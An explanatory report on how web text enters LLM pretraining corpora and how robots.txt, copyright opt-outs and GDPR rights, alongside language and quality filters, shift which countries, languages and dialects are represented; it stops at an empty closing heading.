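# How data rights that differ by country change whose writing AI models are trained on

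## How text enters a training corpus, and who can keep it out

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on existing text. It trains first and longest on the pretraining corpus, before its developer tunes it to behave as an assistant. Large pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the text comes from the public web, from sources such as news articles, shop pages, blogs, forum threads and encyclopedias.

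Many people and organisations would rather keep their writing out of training corpora. Their options depend on where they live, who runs the website and which law applies. A resident of the European Union can invoke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, against a company that uses personal data about them. A newspaper can block the crawlers that collect text from its website, but the readers who comment under its articles cannot. If some populations withhold more of their writing than others, models will learn from a different mix of people than the web contains. Whether this happens, and on what scale, depends first on how a corpus is assembled, because each kind of refusal applies at a particular step and misses any text that arrives by another route.

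### From web page to corpus

Commercial developers publish little about their corpora, so open projects show most clearly how text enters one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every step.

Collection begins with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to further pages. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot. Common Crawl, a non-profit, runs another called CCBot and puts what it collects into a public archive, from which many developers build their corpora. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of this archive, up to the end of 2024. Software then extracted the readable text from each page and discarded the code around it.

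The team next filtered out spam and adult sites by their web addresses, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. They used a language classifier to keep only documents with English text. Together these filters removed 84.6% of the pool and left 38.8 billion documents.

The language filter has the most effect on whose writing is kept. *FineWeb2* (2025) built a multilingual corpus by starting from the documents that an English filter had rejected, which were about 60% of those extracted from Common Crawl. An English-only corpus excludes all of these documents. A Polish-language blogger who blocks every AI crawler therefore doesn't change the Olmo corpus, which would have excluded the blog anyway. English-only corpora are still common. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a recent one, drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl.

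The web also repeats itself a great deal. Crawlers visit the same site many times, and sites copy one another. Removing exact copies took the Olmo pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. A search for near-copies, which kept the most recent version of each, brought it down to 9.8 billion, and a last pass cut repeated passages out of the documents that remained. (*CuraWeb* lost even more to exact copies alone, with 22.4% of documents left.)

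The developer then decides how much of each part of the remaining pool the model will see. The Olmo team sorted its web text into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. A classifier graded each document's quality by its likeness to sample texts, including chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things simply. To set the proportions of topics and sources, the team trained many small models on different blends, tested how well each one predicted the answers to benchmark questions, and used the results to compute which blend should do best. The resulting blend gave more weight to science and software. Educational computer code rose from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the final mix, so the model saw much of it several times. General web text fell from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion.

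Of the initial 252.6 billion documents, roughly 3.15 billion, or about one in eighty, contributed any text to the final mix. Many of the lost documents were copies, so the loss of distinct writing is smaller than the ratio suggests. Still, the developer's own choices remove so much text that any effect of data rights has to be compared with theirs. None of the steps sorts text by its author's country, though the language filter comes close.

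### Where each refusal acts

Website owners can first refuse at the crawl, through robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website that names crawlers and lists the paths each may or may not fetch. A crawler follows the rules listed under its own name or, if there are none, the rules for all crawlers. If the file has neither, the crawler may fetch everything. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the current standard, states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". To enforce a refusal, the owner has to set the server to block the crawler.

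Because robots.txt blocks crawlers by name, a site that blocks GPTBot but not CCBot still gives its pages to Common Crawl, where any developer can take them. The file also covers only the site it sits on, so if another site has copied an article, crawlers can still collect the copy. Deduplication will not catch that copy, because the blocked original is not in the pool to match it against.

Blocking crawlers in robots.txt does not remove pages that have already been collected. A page that Common Crawl fetched in 2016 remains in the archive after its owner blocks crawlers in 2024. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, the report on a Swiss family of open models, note that developers who take account of robots.txt typically do so only when crawling. For their own corpus, they took the robots.txt files of large domains as they stood in January 2025 and applied them to crawls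 going back to 2013, deleting any pages the files blocked. Applying robots.txt to text already collected makes it a much stronger control.

Google and Apple each use one crawler for search and other purposes, so a site that blocked it would disappear from that company's search results. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how websites and artists respond to AI crawlers, explains that a site can instead opt out of AI training by disallowing Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended in its robots.txt file. Neither name belongs to an actual crawler. The company still fetches the page but has to exclude it from training later, a step outsiders cannot observe.

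A copyright opt-out, which tells AI developers that a rightholder does not want a work used for training, can take effect when pages are crawled or when the collected text is filtered, depending on how the rightholder expresses it. In practice, opt-outs are also mostly expressed through robots.txt. An early draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act required signatories to respect the file if they wanted to rely on the copyright exception for text and data mining, as *Somesite I Used To Crawl* reports. Few sites use the alternatives. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found "noai" tags and similar markers inside the page on fewer than 0.2% of the websites it analysed. Sites can also forbid training in their terms of service, which can be much more detailed. But *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024)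 observed that most automatic crawlers ignored such terms, and that a site's terms frequently disagreed with its robots.txt.

A social media company that trains on its own users' posts can honour a GDPR objection because it knows which account belongs to the person who objects, and can leave that account out when it assembles the data. Crawled text isn't linked to accounts, so a developer would have to search billions of documents for one person. The open projects instead rely on general filters for personal data. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, and the Olmo team removed 4.9% of its remaining PDF documents because they looked like private records, such as bank statements. These filters apply to everyone's text regardless of their legal rights, and they do not remove people's opinions. Deleting a document from a corpus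 also does not by itself alter a model that has already trained on it.

| Control | Who holds it | What it removes | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR objection or erasure | The person whom the data concern | Personal data about that person, unless an exception applies | Assembly of a platform's own data; filtering of crawled text |
| Copyright opt-out | The rightholder, who may be the author or a publisher | The protected work | Crawling or filtering |
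| robots.txt | Whoever controls the website | Pages or whole sites, for the crawlers it covers | Crawling; filtering, if the developer applies it to old crawls |

### The holder is often not the speaker

These controls mostly do not let people withdraw their own words. Article 21 of the GDPR, in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives a right to object to the "data subject", the person whom the data concern. The right applies, among other cases, where a company relies on legitimate interest, the ground that allows processing without consent unless the person's rights outweigh the company's interest. If a tenant in Munich answers a legal question on an American forum and names her landlord, the landlord is the data subject for the sentence about him. The tenant can object only to the extent that the post is also data about her, which it may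 well be if she writes under her own name. If she uses a pseudonym that nobody can connect with her, she may have little basis for an objection.

Her landlord's right to object has limits too. The company may keep using the data if it has compelling legitimate reasons or needs the data for certain legal claims, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data*. The separate right to have data deleted has to be balanced against interests such as free expression, according to ISW Legal's summary, *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*.

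A forum's owners control its robots.txt file, so someone who posts an answer there may own the copyright in it and still have nowhere to put a signal that a crawler would read. If the owners lift their restrictions on a crawler, the change applies to her answer too. Stack Exchange, whose users write the questions and answers on its sites, made a licensing agreement with OpenAI, and *Somesite I Used To Crawl* lists it among the companies whose sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, from robots.txt.

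Even artists with their own websites have limited control over AI training, because the hosting company largely determines whether their work is open to it. The same study looked at 1,182 artists' websites, taken from the member lists of two American associations. Eight companies hosted more than 78% of them, and only one of the eight services, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace offered a single setting to block AI crawlers, which 17% of its artists had turned on. ArtStation's robots.txt blocked no AI crawlers, while Carbonmade's blocked GPTBot and CCBot for every customer. An opt-out that a platform or host sets for its customers unless they change it can be called a vendor default. Carbonmade's was an extreme form, since its customers could not change it. Of the 203 artists who answered the study's survey, 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

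Site owners and hosts, some of them abroad, decide whether a site blocks crawlers, so a higher count of blocking sites in one country than in another doesn't show that people in the first country object more.

### Over-represented compared with what?

A population is over- or under-represented in a corpus when its share of the corpus is larger or smaller than its share of a baseline, such as the world's population or its internet users. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. According to Common Crawl's statistics, addresses ending in .de supplied 4.37% of its pages in 2026. Germany has 84 million people, 93% of them online, according to the Reuters Institute's *Germany* (2026). *Year in review 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, counts 6 billion people online worldwide and 2.2 billion offline. Germany therefore has about 1.0% of the world's population and 1.3% of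 its internet users, so .de pages are over-represented more than fourfold relative to population and more than threefold relative to internet users.

The excess nearly disappears when the baseline is the web itself. In August, W3Techs (2026), a firm that surveys web technology, found that 3.9% of all websites had .de addresses. But 4.37% looks low against the share of websites hosted in Germany, which W3Techs (2026) put at 14.4% in June among sites whose server location is known. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because German data centres host many foreign sites. The .de ending is also an imperfect stand-in for German writers, since some Germans write on sites with .com or .net addresses, which belong to no country and accounted for about 45% of Common Crawl's pages in 2026.

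Skrenta (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Update*, a message to users of Common Crawl, that Common Crawl's data should be "representative of the open web". The organisation acknowledges that its archive falls short of this standard, saying that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Even a corpus that matched the web perfectly could be far from representative of humanity, because some people publish more than others.

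The useful baseline for measuring the effect of data rights is a narrower one, the same corpus as it would have been if nobody had refused the use of their writing. The wider baselines then show whether refusals moved a group's share of the corpus towards its share of the population or away from it.

### How refusals change a group's share

The effect follows from simple arithmetic. Let *s* be a group's share of the text before anyone refuses. Let *r* be its refusal rate, the share of its text that opt-outs, objections or the developer's own decisions withhold, and let *R* be the average refusal rate of the whole corpus. If the corpus began with *T* tokens, the group now contributes *sT*(1 − *r*) of them, and the total has shrunk to *T*(1 − *R*). Dividing the one by the other gives

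share afterwards = *s*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *R*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a group wrote 10% of the available text and withholds 20% of its writing from training, while everyone else withholds 5%. In total, 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.065 of the text is withheld, which leaves 0.935. The group's share of the remaining text is 0.10 × 0.80 / 0.935, or about 8.6%. The group withheld a fifth of its writing but lost about a seventh of its share, because the others withheld some too.

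If every group refuses at the same rate, *r* equals *R*, the two brackets cancel and all shares stay the same. If everybody withheld half of their text, the corpus would be half the size but have the same composition. A high refusal rate alone is therefore not evidence of skew, which arises only when rates differ between groups. The difference must be large to change the shares much. If nobody else refused anything, a group with 10% of the corpus would have to withhold about 53% of its text to fall to 5%. An English-only filter has the same effect as a refusal rate close to 100% for most other languages.

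Applying the same invented rates to the real share of .de pages would lower it from 4.37% to about 3.7%. That is still far above Germany's 1.0% share of the world's population, but the share of .de pages would go from slightly above to slightly below the 3.9% of websites that have a .de address.

The rates in the formula have to be measured in text, not websites. One large news site can hold more text than thousands of small shops' sites, so if the large sites are the ones that block, a modest percentage of sites may account for a far greater percentage of tokens. A refusal also removes more text from the final corpus if the quality filter would have kept the site's pages than if it would have discarded them.

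### Skew inside a group

Refusals can change the mix of views within a single population's text, as well as the balance between populations. Suppose half of a country's text favours some view, and authors on that side refuse at a rate of 20% while the rest refuse at 5%. Of every 100 tokens, 40 remain from the first side and 47.5 from the second, so the view's share of the country's remaining text falls from 50% to 40 / 87.5, or about 45.7%.

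A count by country would not show this. The country has refused 12.5% of its text, and if the rest of the world also refused 12.5%, the country's share of the corpus would stay the same. Giving the country more weight in the final mix would not help either, because it would multiply the text on both sides equally and leave the view's share at 45.7%.

Such differences are likely because the people and organisations that refuse are probably not a random sample of their country. For instance, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58% of news outlets rated politically neutral blocked GPTBot, against 4.1% of those rated right-leaning. Outsiders can measure such gaps because robots.txt files are public. But only the company that receives GDPR objections knows how many there were, and it may know nothing about the views of the people who sent them.

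## Where training text comes from before anyone opts out

### Languages in the crawl and in the world

English has a far larger share of Common Crawl's pages than of the world's speakers. In the July 2026 crawl, 40.6% of pages were mainly in English, 1.3% in Turkish, 0.7% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). These figures come from CLD2, a program that guesses a page's main language from its text.

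*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' proficiency in 30 languages, lists the languages' shares of pages in the March 2026 crawl beside their numbers of speakers. The table gives some of these figures. Its last column divides each language's share of pages by its speakers' share of the world's 8.2 billion people, so a value of 1 would mean proportional representation.

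| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 or more | 41.06% | 2.2 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 3.6 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.37 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.68 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% | 4.2 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 9.4 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.05 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 8.4 |
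| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.01 |

In proportion to its speakers, English is less over-represented than German, Polish or Czech. It dominates because it is still over-represented and has the most speakers. At the other end of the scale, Tamil has 85 million speakers but only slightly more pages than Icelandic, which has 370,000 speakers. Some of this is measurement error, since CLD2 tends to undercount languages in non-Latin scripts. But Tagalog uses the Latin alphabet and is even more under-represented than Tamil. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the Philippine internet being largely in English. Filipinos may be writing plenty of text that is counted as English.

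Unequal internet access explains only part of why English is over-represented. English speakers make up 18% of the world's population. Even if all 1.5 billion of them were online, they would make up only 25% of the world's 6 billion internet users, so something else must account for the rest of English's 41% share. Pages on .de domains are also over-represented, even relative to Germany's share of internet users.

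Part of the remainder may come from the crawl itself. Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. W3Techs found English on 49.7% of websites in June 2026, but OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026), from an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19%. If OBDILCI is right, English's share of Common Crawl is about twice its share of the web, and Chinese's is about a quarter. However, OBDILCI's figures are partly estimates, and W3Techs counts websites, while OBDILCI and Common Crawl count pages. None of the three counts tokens. In December 2024 Common Crawl started a project to reduce its surplus of English with the help of people who speak other languages.

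Corpora that keep every language still show much of the same pattern. *Infini-News* (2026) collects 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, of which about 507 million (39%) are in English.

Who writes the text also varies by language, which a language's share of a corpus doesn't show. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media in FineWeb2, the multilingual corpus described earlier, and found that they supplied 5.3% of the Arabic pages and 3.4% of the Turkish ones. Chinese state media also have many pages, but their share is 0.2% because the corpus contains so much other Chinese text. In several languages with little text online, the outlets of one or a few governments supply between 5% and 18% of the pages, so adding more text in such a language may also add more of a government's point of view.

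Some pages have no human author. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated that English-only pages in Common Crawl were more likely than bilingual ones to contain text that AI generated or edited, and that the gap grew from 2.2 percentage points in February 2023 to 12.7 in August 2026. If pages in other languages resemble the bilingual ones, English makes up a smaller share of the archive's human writing than of its pages. This conclusion is uncertain because the accuracy of the study's AI detector varies between languages.

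### How researchers locate a text

Data rights mostly depend on the country, and a text's language is a poor guide to where its author lives. Web pages rarely state this, so researchers infer it from the web address, the server's location, places the text mentions or what authors say about themselves.

The ending of a web address is the easiest clue to collect about where a page comes from. In Common Crawl's figures for 2026, the endings of European countries account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%. North American endings account for only 1.6%, which greatly understates North American writing because American sites mostly use .com. Generic endings like .com, which belong to no country, made up 55% of the addresses in a Common Crawl snapshot from 2025. They don't identify a language either, since about a third of .com websites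 are in languages other than English, according to W3Techs. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) points out that even a national ending is a clue to geography that doesn't identify where contributors are. For example, a shop in Vienna can sell to Germans from a .de address.

The share of pages with each country's domain ending also depends on how the crawler collects pages. Pages ending in .uk fell from 1.75% of Common Crawl in 2022 to 0.77% in 2023, then rose to 2.09% in 2024. The Brazilian and Australian shares also halved in 2023 and more than recovered the next year. It is unlikely that people in all three countries stopped publishing for the same year, so a change in what the crawler collected is the more likely cause. Someone comparing only the 2022 and 2023 crawls could easily mistake the fall for a wave of opt-outs.

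Server location is a useful guide to where text comes from because every web page sits on a server. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up the server locations of 175,000 pages from C4, an English corpus that Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The United States hosted 51.3% of them, or about 90,000 pages. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many, or fewer than 30, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The method exaggerates the gap by an unknown amount, because a Lagos newspaper hosted in Virginia counts as American. Some services also keep copies of a page around the world and deliver the nearest one, so a researcher in the United States will tend to reach an American copy.

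Place names in the text need more interpretation. Buffalo can be a city or an animal, and Cambridge can be in England or Massachusetts. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of identifying countries from image captions, using captions whose countries they knew. In a test with about 57,000 places from around the world, matching words against a database of place names recovered 80% of the countries, but only 24% of its answers were correct. Their own method, which had a language model extract the place names, look them up in the database and choose a country, recovered 91%, and 97% of its answers were correct.

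The method can even change which country ranks first. Nayeem and Rafiei matched a fixed list of names against a dataset of 12 million captioned images and found Iceland ahead of the United States, by 10.2% to 10.0%. In the same dataset, Basu and colleagues found the United States first, though they looked only at captions that mentioned certain common things. Better software cannot fix the deeper problem that text about a country may come from somewhere else. For example, a blogger in Toronto who writes about a holiday in Nairobi produces Canadian text full of Kenyan place names.

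In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) came closest to locating authors. They collected 10.3 million websites with English text and an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and used software to match each site to the country its page named most often. This placed 63.2% of the sites, whereas country-code domains such as .uk would have placed only 10.4%. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for most of the sites, followed by India, Canada and Australia. When the team checked 200 of the pages by hand, the country was correct for about 79% of the sites that the software had placed. The software can misplace a company that lists its export markets, and the data exclude sites without an "about" page.

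### Which countries appear in datasets

Another approach is to count the datasets that researchers publish about each country. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 dataset records from the main archive of research papers on language technology. Most are collections for particular tasks, such as translation or question answering, rather than pretraining corpora. A dataset was linked to a country only if the paper describing it gave direct evidence that the data came from or concerned that country. Only 18.2% of the records met this standard, but some covered several countries, so there were 4,421 links in total. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany held 36.4% of the links, while 39 of 197 countries had none.

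The top five countries have about two-fifths of the world's people, so their combined share is less lopsided than it sounds. The imbalance is mostly among those five. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and 14% of the links, while India has about 18% of the population and 5% of the links. A clearer sign of imbalance is that 121 countries had ten records or fewer.

A country with no records in *AtlasNLP* may still have datasets. English appears in 71% of the records that the team could not link to a country, against 50% of those it could, and many of the unlinked records may come from places where people use English. The count also leaves out size, so a dataset of a thousand sentences counts the same as one of a billion. *AtlasNLP* is therefore better evidence of what researchers study and document than of how much text a model is trained on.

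Text in one language can come mostly from a few countries. France, Switzerland and Canada account for about 63% of the country links of French-language datasets, so a developer who adds French data may add little from Senegal or Côte d'Ivoire. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, institutions abroad, working without a domestic partner, produced most of the datasets about the country. Egyptian institutions took part in only 11% of the datasets about Egypt.

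Image datasets, used to train models that draw or interpret pictures, are similarly concentrated. Basu and colleagues examined captions that mention any of twenty common things, such as houses, roads and flags, in three large datasets with English captions. Over half of the captions named no place. Among those that did, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In one of the datasets, drawn from Common Crawl, the number of captions naming places in a country correlated at 0.84 with the size of its economy (1 is a perfect correlation), but at only 0.34 with its number of internet users.

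For eight of the things, the team could also compare each country's share of the captions with its share of the real objects, using counts of cars, hotels, beaches and so on from sources such as UN statistics. By this standard, a country with few cars can have few pictures of cars without being under-represented. The team called a country under-represented if its share of the captions was less than two-thirds of its share of the real objects, and over-represented if it was more than one and a half times that share. On average, 33.8% of countries were under-represented and 32.4% were over-represented.

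These captions show what is in a picture, not who wrote about it, so a British tourist's photograph of a Kenyan beach counts for Kenya. A country can also have many images with little variety. Norway had more images than Mexico, but they were less varied, and a great many showed mountains and bridges.

The mix of places represented changes considerably with the language of the captions. South America's share rose from 1.8% in English captions to 26.4% in Spanish ones. Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar shift in texts that accompany images on Wikipedia, where the United States accounted for 20.0% of country references in English but 8.5% in a balanced sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. Yet the ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of the references in that sample. Adding languages to a corpus would therefore reduce the American share but do little to increase the share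 of poor countries.

### What filters remove

Developers then filter the text the crawler has collected, and their filters can remove some groups' text at higher rates than others'. The best-known early evidence comes from C4, whose builders deleted every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, most of them sexual terms or slurs. This removed about 8% of the documents left by the other filters but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of the deleted documents by subject, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, law or politics.

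They also sorted documents by dialect, using a model trained on tweets and American census data. The word list had deleted 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining corpus. These figures imply that its share before the deletion was only about 0.11%, so the list worsened an already severe shortage. The dialect model probably assigns much formal prose by Black authors to White-aligned English, so the percentages describe styles of writing and not the race of the writers.

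Lucy and colleagues ran the broadest test by region. They took a random page from each of their 10.3 million websites and applied ten filters from the pipelines of well-known models. Six filters scored quality, using rules or likeness to texts such as Wikipedia, and four detected whether a page was in English. Developers set different thresholds, so for most filters the team used a common one that removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages.

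Several of the filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. The quality rules written for Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% of those from Northern Europe. CLD2, when used as an English filter, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of this, since 29% of Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group about products and equipment that most filters scored poorly. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four language filters after the team allowed for topic and length. Many of these pages mixed English with another language, and the filters sometimes failed to recognise English full of local names. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores.

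Topic generally had more effect than region on which pages the quality filters kept. Each filter tended to favour pages on the same subjects as the texts it was trained on, so those trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia users had linked to favoured news sites. The Gopher rules removed about 28% of all pages. By the formula for shares, a region with 10% of the pages before filtering and Eastern Asia's removal rate would have about 9.5% of the pages that remained.

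These filters are now old, and their regional rates do not apply to newer ones. Olmo 3's grader uses chatbot and forum samples. If it behaves like the classifiers that Lucy and colleagues tested, it will favour clear, chatty explanations over formal writing or product pages, wherever they come from. Its effect on a region would then depend on what people there publish in English.

Newer language filters still disagree on languages with the least text. *Infini-News* ran two recent classifiers over the same articles, and their counts for English differed by only 3%. For languages with few articles, one classifier tended to find more than the other, particularly among African and Indo-Aryan languages. A developer's choice of classifier can therefore affect how much text in a small language gets into a corpus. Common Crawl has helped build a language identification test that covers 109 languages,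 as part of an effort to improve the coverage of its crawls.

Researchers select text again when they package it for others to use. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compared Common Crawl with the datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Russian made up 6.5% of the crawl's pages but 0.5% of the datasets' volume, and Chinese made up 5.6% of the pages but 1.0% of the volume. English made up 42.1% of the pages and 57.4% of the volume, not counting multilingual datasets that include it.

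### The causes ranked by size

No study has measured all of these causes in the same unit, but their sizes differ enough to rank them roughly. Publishing habits and the choice of language have the largest effect. Polish has about 400 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog, and differences in internet access are far too small to explain that gap. Page counts cannot fully separate the two causes. A Filipino who blogs in English publishes as much as one who blogs in Tagalog, but does not add to the Tagalog count. The low figure for Arabic could reflect less publishing, more writing in other languages or less thorough crawling.

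An English-only filter outranks even these, but only in the corpora that use one.

Internet access has the next largest effect. About 73% of the world's people are online, so differences in access can raise the English share by a factor of about 1.4 at most. They matter more for poorly connected countries. If only a third of a country's people are online, its share of the world's internet users is less than half its share of the world's population. Quality filters usually have the smallest effect, changing a region's share by a few per cent, although C4's word list cut the share of African American English by more than a third.

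If nobody else withheld anything, a region with 10% of the text would need to withhold about 5% of its writing to lose as much of its share as Eastern Asia would under the Gopher rules. Under the same assumption, Polish sites would need to withhold about 76% of their writing to reduce Polish's share of the text to its speakers' share of the world's population.

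## What European data-protection rights remove from web text

The GDPR gives people rights over information about themselves, but no right to keep a whole website or a population's writing out of a training corpus. How much text a developer removes because of the GDPR depends on whether the law applies to the developer, whether people make requests, and how much surrounding text the developer discards along with the personal details.

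### Personal data on a public page

Suppose a woman in Lyon blogs under her own name. In one post she names her neighbour, complains that he parks across her gate, and adds that he has been off work with depression. The post contains personal data about both of them. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads EU supervision of many large technology companies, defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. This includes opinions, as well as information that anyone can read online. Calling the neighbour "the man at number 14" instead would still identify him to readers who knew the street. A page about pruning roses may contain no personal data except its author's name.

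A developer with an office in the EU has to follow the GDPR when it trains a model as part of that office's activities, even if its servers are elsewhere. The people in the data can live anywhere, so a blogger in Brazil has the same rights against a French developer as one in Lyon. The GDPR also covers a developer with no EU office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, and its use of the data relates to the offer or monitoring. An American company that sells a chatbot in France would struggle to argue that training the chatbot is unrelated to selling it. A university laboratory in Texas that trains a model for its own experiments is probably outside the law, even if its corpus includes the Lyon blog.

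Regulators have applied these rules to companies abroad. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority acted against OpenAI, which had no office in the EU at the time. The company introduced a form that let Europeans, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to training.

The GDPR also requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. One ground is consent, but a developer that trains on billions of pages cannot find and ask everyone they mention. Another is a contract with the person, but someone who is merely mentioned on a page usually has no contract with the developer. This usually leaves a private company with legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that developers already often rely on this ground for training, though its use has been legally contentious.

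### The legitimate-interest test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data-protection authorities, explained how the legitimate-interest ground applies to AI in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. A company must show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data for that interest, and that the person's rights do not outweigh it.

An interest qualifies if it is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as an example, so the developer that copied the Lyon blog should pass this part easily.

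Necessity is harder to show. The developer needs a great deal of everyday French, and blogs are a good source of it, but the developer does not need the neighbour's name. Although it could argue that nobody can collect everyday French at this scale without collecting some names, it could still mask them before training. The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would serve the same purpose, so in this example the necessity requirement is a reason to edit the post rather than discard it.

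The balance then depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. The blogger published the post herself and knows that strangers can read it, but her neighbour has no relationship with the developer and may not know that the post exists. He could also suffer more harm if a model repeated the remark about his health to an employer. Use of the same post may therefore pass the test for the blogger but not for her neighbour. The developer can improve its position with safeguards suggested by the EDPB, such as masking personal details, leaving a reasonable interval between collection and training, and letting people opt out without giving reasons.

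His depression raises a separate problem. Health is one of the GDPR's special categories, like religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and legitimate interest alone does not permit the use of such data. An exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves, but the blogger published this. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. Applying this strictly would make nearly all web crawls unlawful. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, is more practical. In its 2025 guidance on web scraping, it asks developers to avoid sources likely to contain sensitive data and to delete any they still collect, and it accepts that some may remain.

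### From request to deletion

The neighbour first has to learn that a developer has the post. A company that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person it describes must normally tell that person within a month. But it may publish a general notice instead if contacting everyone would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and developers that train on web pages rely on this exception. The neighbour therefore receives no message, and would have to read the notice, suspect that the blog is in the corpus and ask the developer whether it holds data about him. This probably prevents more objections than any legal restriction does, since few people search for themselves in other people's blogs and then write to an AI company.

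If he objects under Article 21, he has to give reasons relating to his own situation, such as the disclosure of his illness. The company must then stop using the data unless an exception applies. It has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex. While it decides, he can require it to suspend its use of the data.

The developer also has to find the text. A search for the neighbour's name will return pages about other people who share it, and will miss any page that calls him "the man at number 14". The GDPR allows a company to reply that it cannot identify someone in its data, but the person may then supply further details, and the CNIL's guidance on individual rights applies this to training data. If the neighbour sends the page's address or the passage itself, the developer can search for an exact copy. This is technically similar to the deduplication that developers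 already perform, but it will miss translations, paraphrases and copies with a changed word.

Once the company accepts the objection, the neighbour can have the data about him erased. His right covers only the remark about his parking and his health. The company could cut that remark or replace his name, but it is simplest to drop the whole post. The corpus would then also lose everything else the blogger wrote in that post, although she never objected. Even a complete list of the people who objected would therefore not show whose writing had been removed.

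The post is still on the blog, so the next crawl will collect it again. The EDPB therefore suggests that developers keep opt-out lists. Before any collection takes place, people could identify themselves and name the sites from which they do not want their data collected. The CNIL recommends a similar measure. Awkwardly, the developer must then store details about the people who asked it not to. The list also binds only the developer that keeps it, so the neighbour would have to repeat his request to every other company. If the developer has passed its corpus on, it must tell the recipients about the erasure where it reasonably can, but it may not know who downloaded a public dataset.

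### A model that has already trained

Deleting the post from the corpus affects only models trained afterwards. The neighbour's rights over the current model depend on whether it contains personal data, which Opinion 28/2024 says must be decided case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training text, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. If the model meets this standard, the GDPR does not apply to it, and the neighbour's request applies only to the corpus.

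If it does not, the CNIL expects the developer to test the model with suitable questions to find out what it has retained about the person. The developer should then retrain the model where that is proportionate, and may handle several requests together in a periodic retraining. Where retraining would cost too much, filters can stop the model from producing the data. The CNIL prefers general filters for personal information to a blacklist of people who have complained, because a blacklist can reveal who complained. A filter does not change the training text, so the model has still learned from the blogger's post, although users do not see one part of it.

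According to the EDPB, if a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order the developer to delete part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, depending on the circumstances. An order to delete a dataset could remove more text than years of individual requests.

### Do these rights fit training data?

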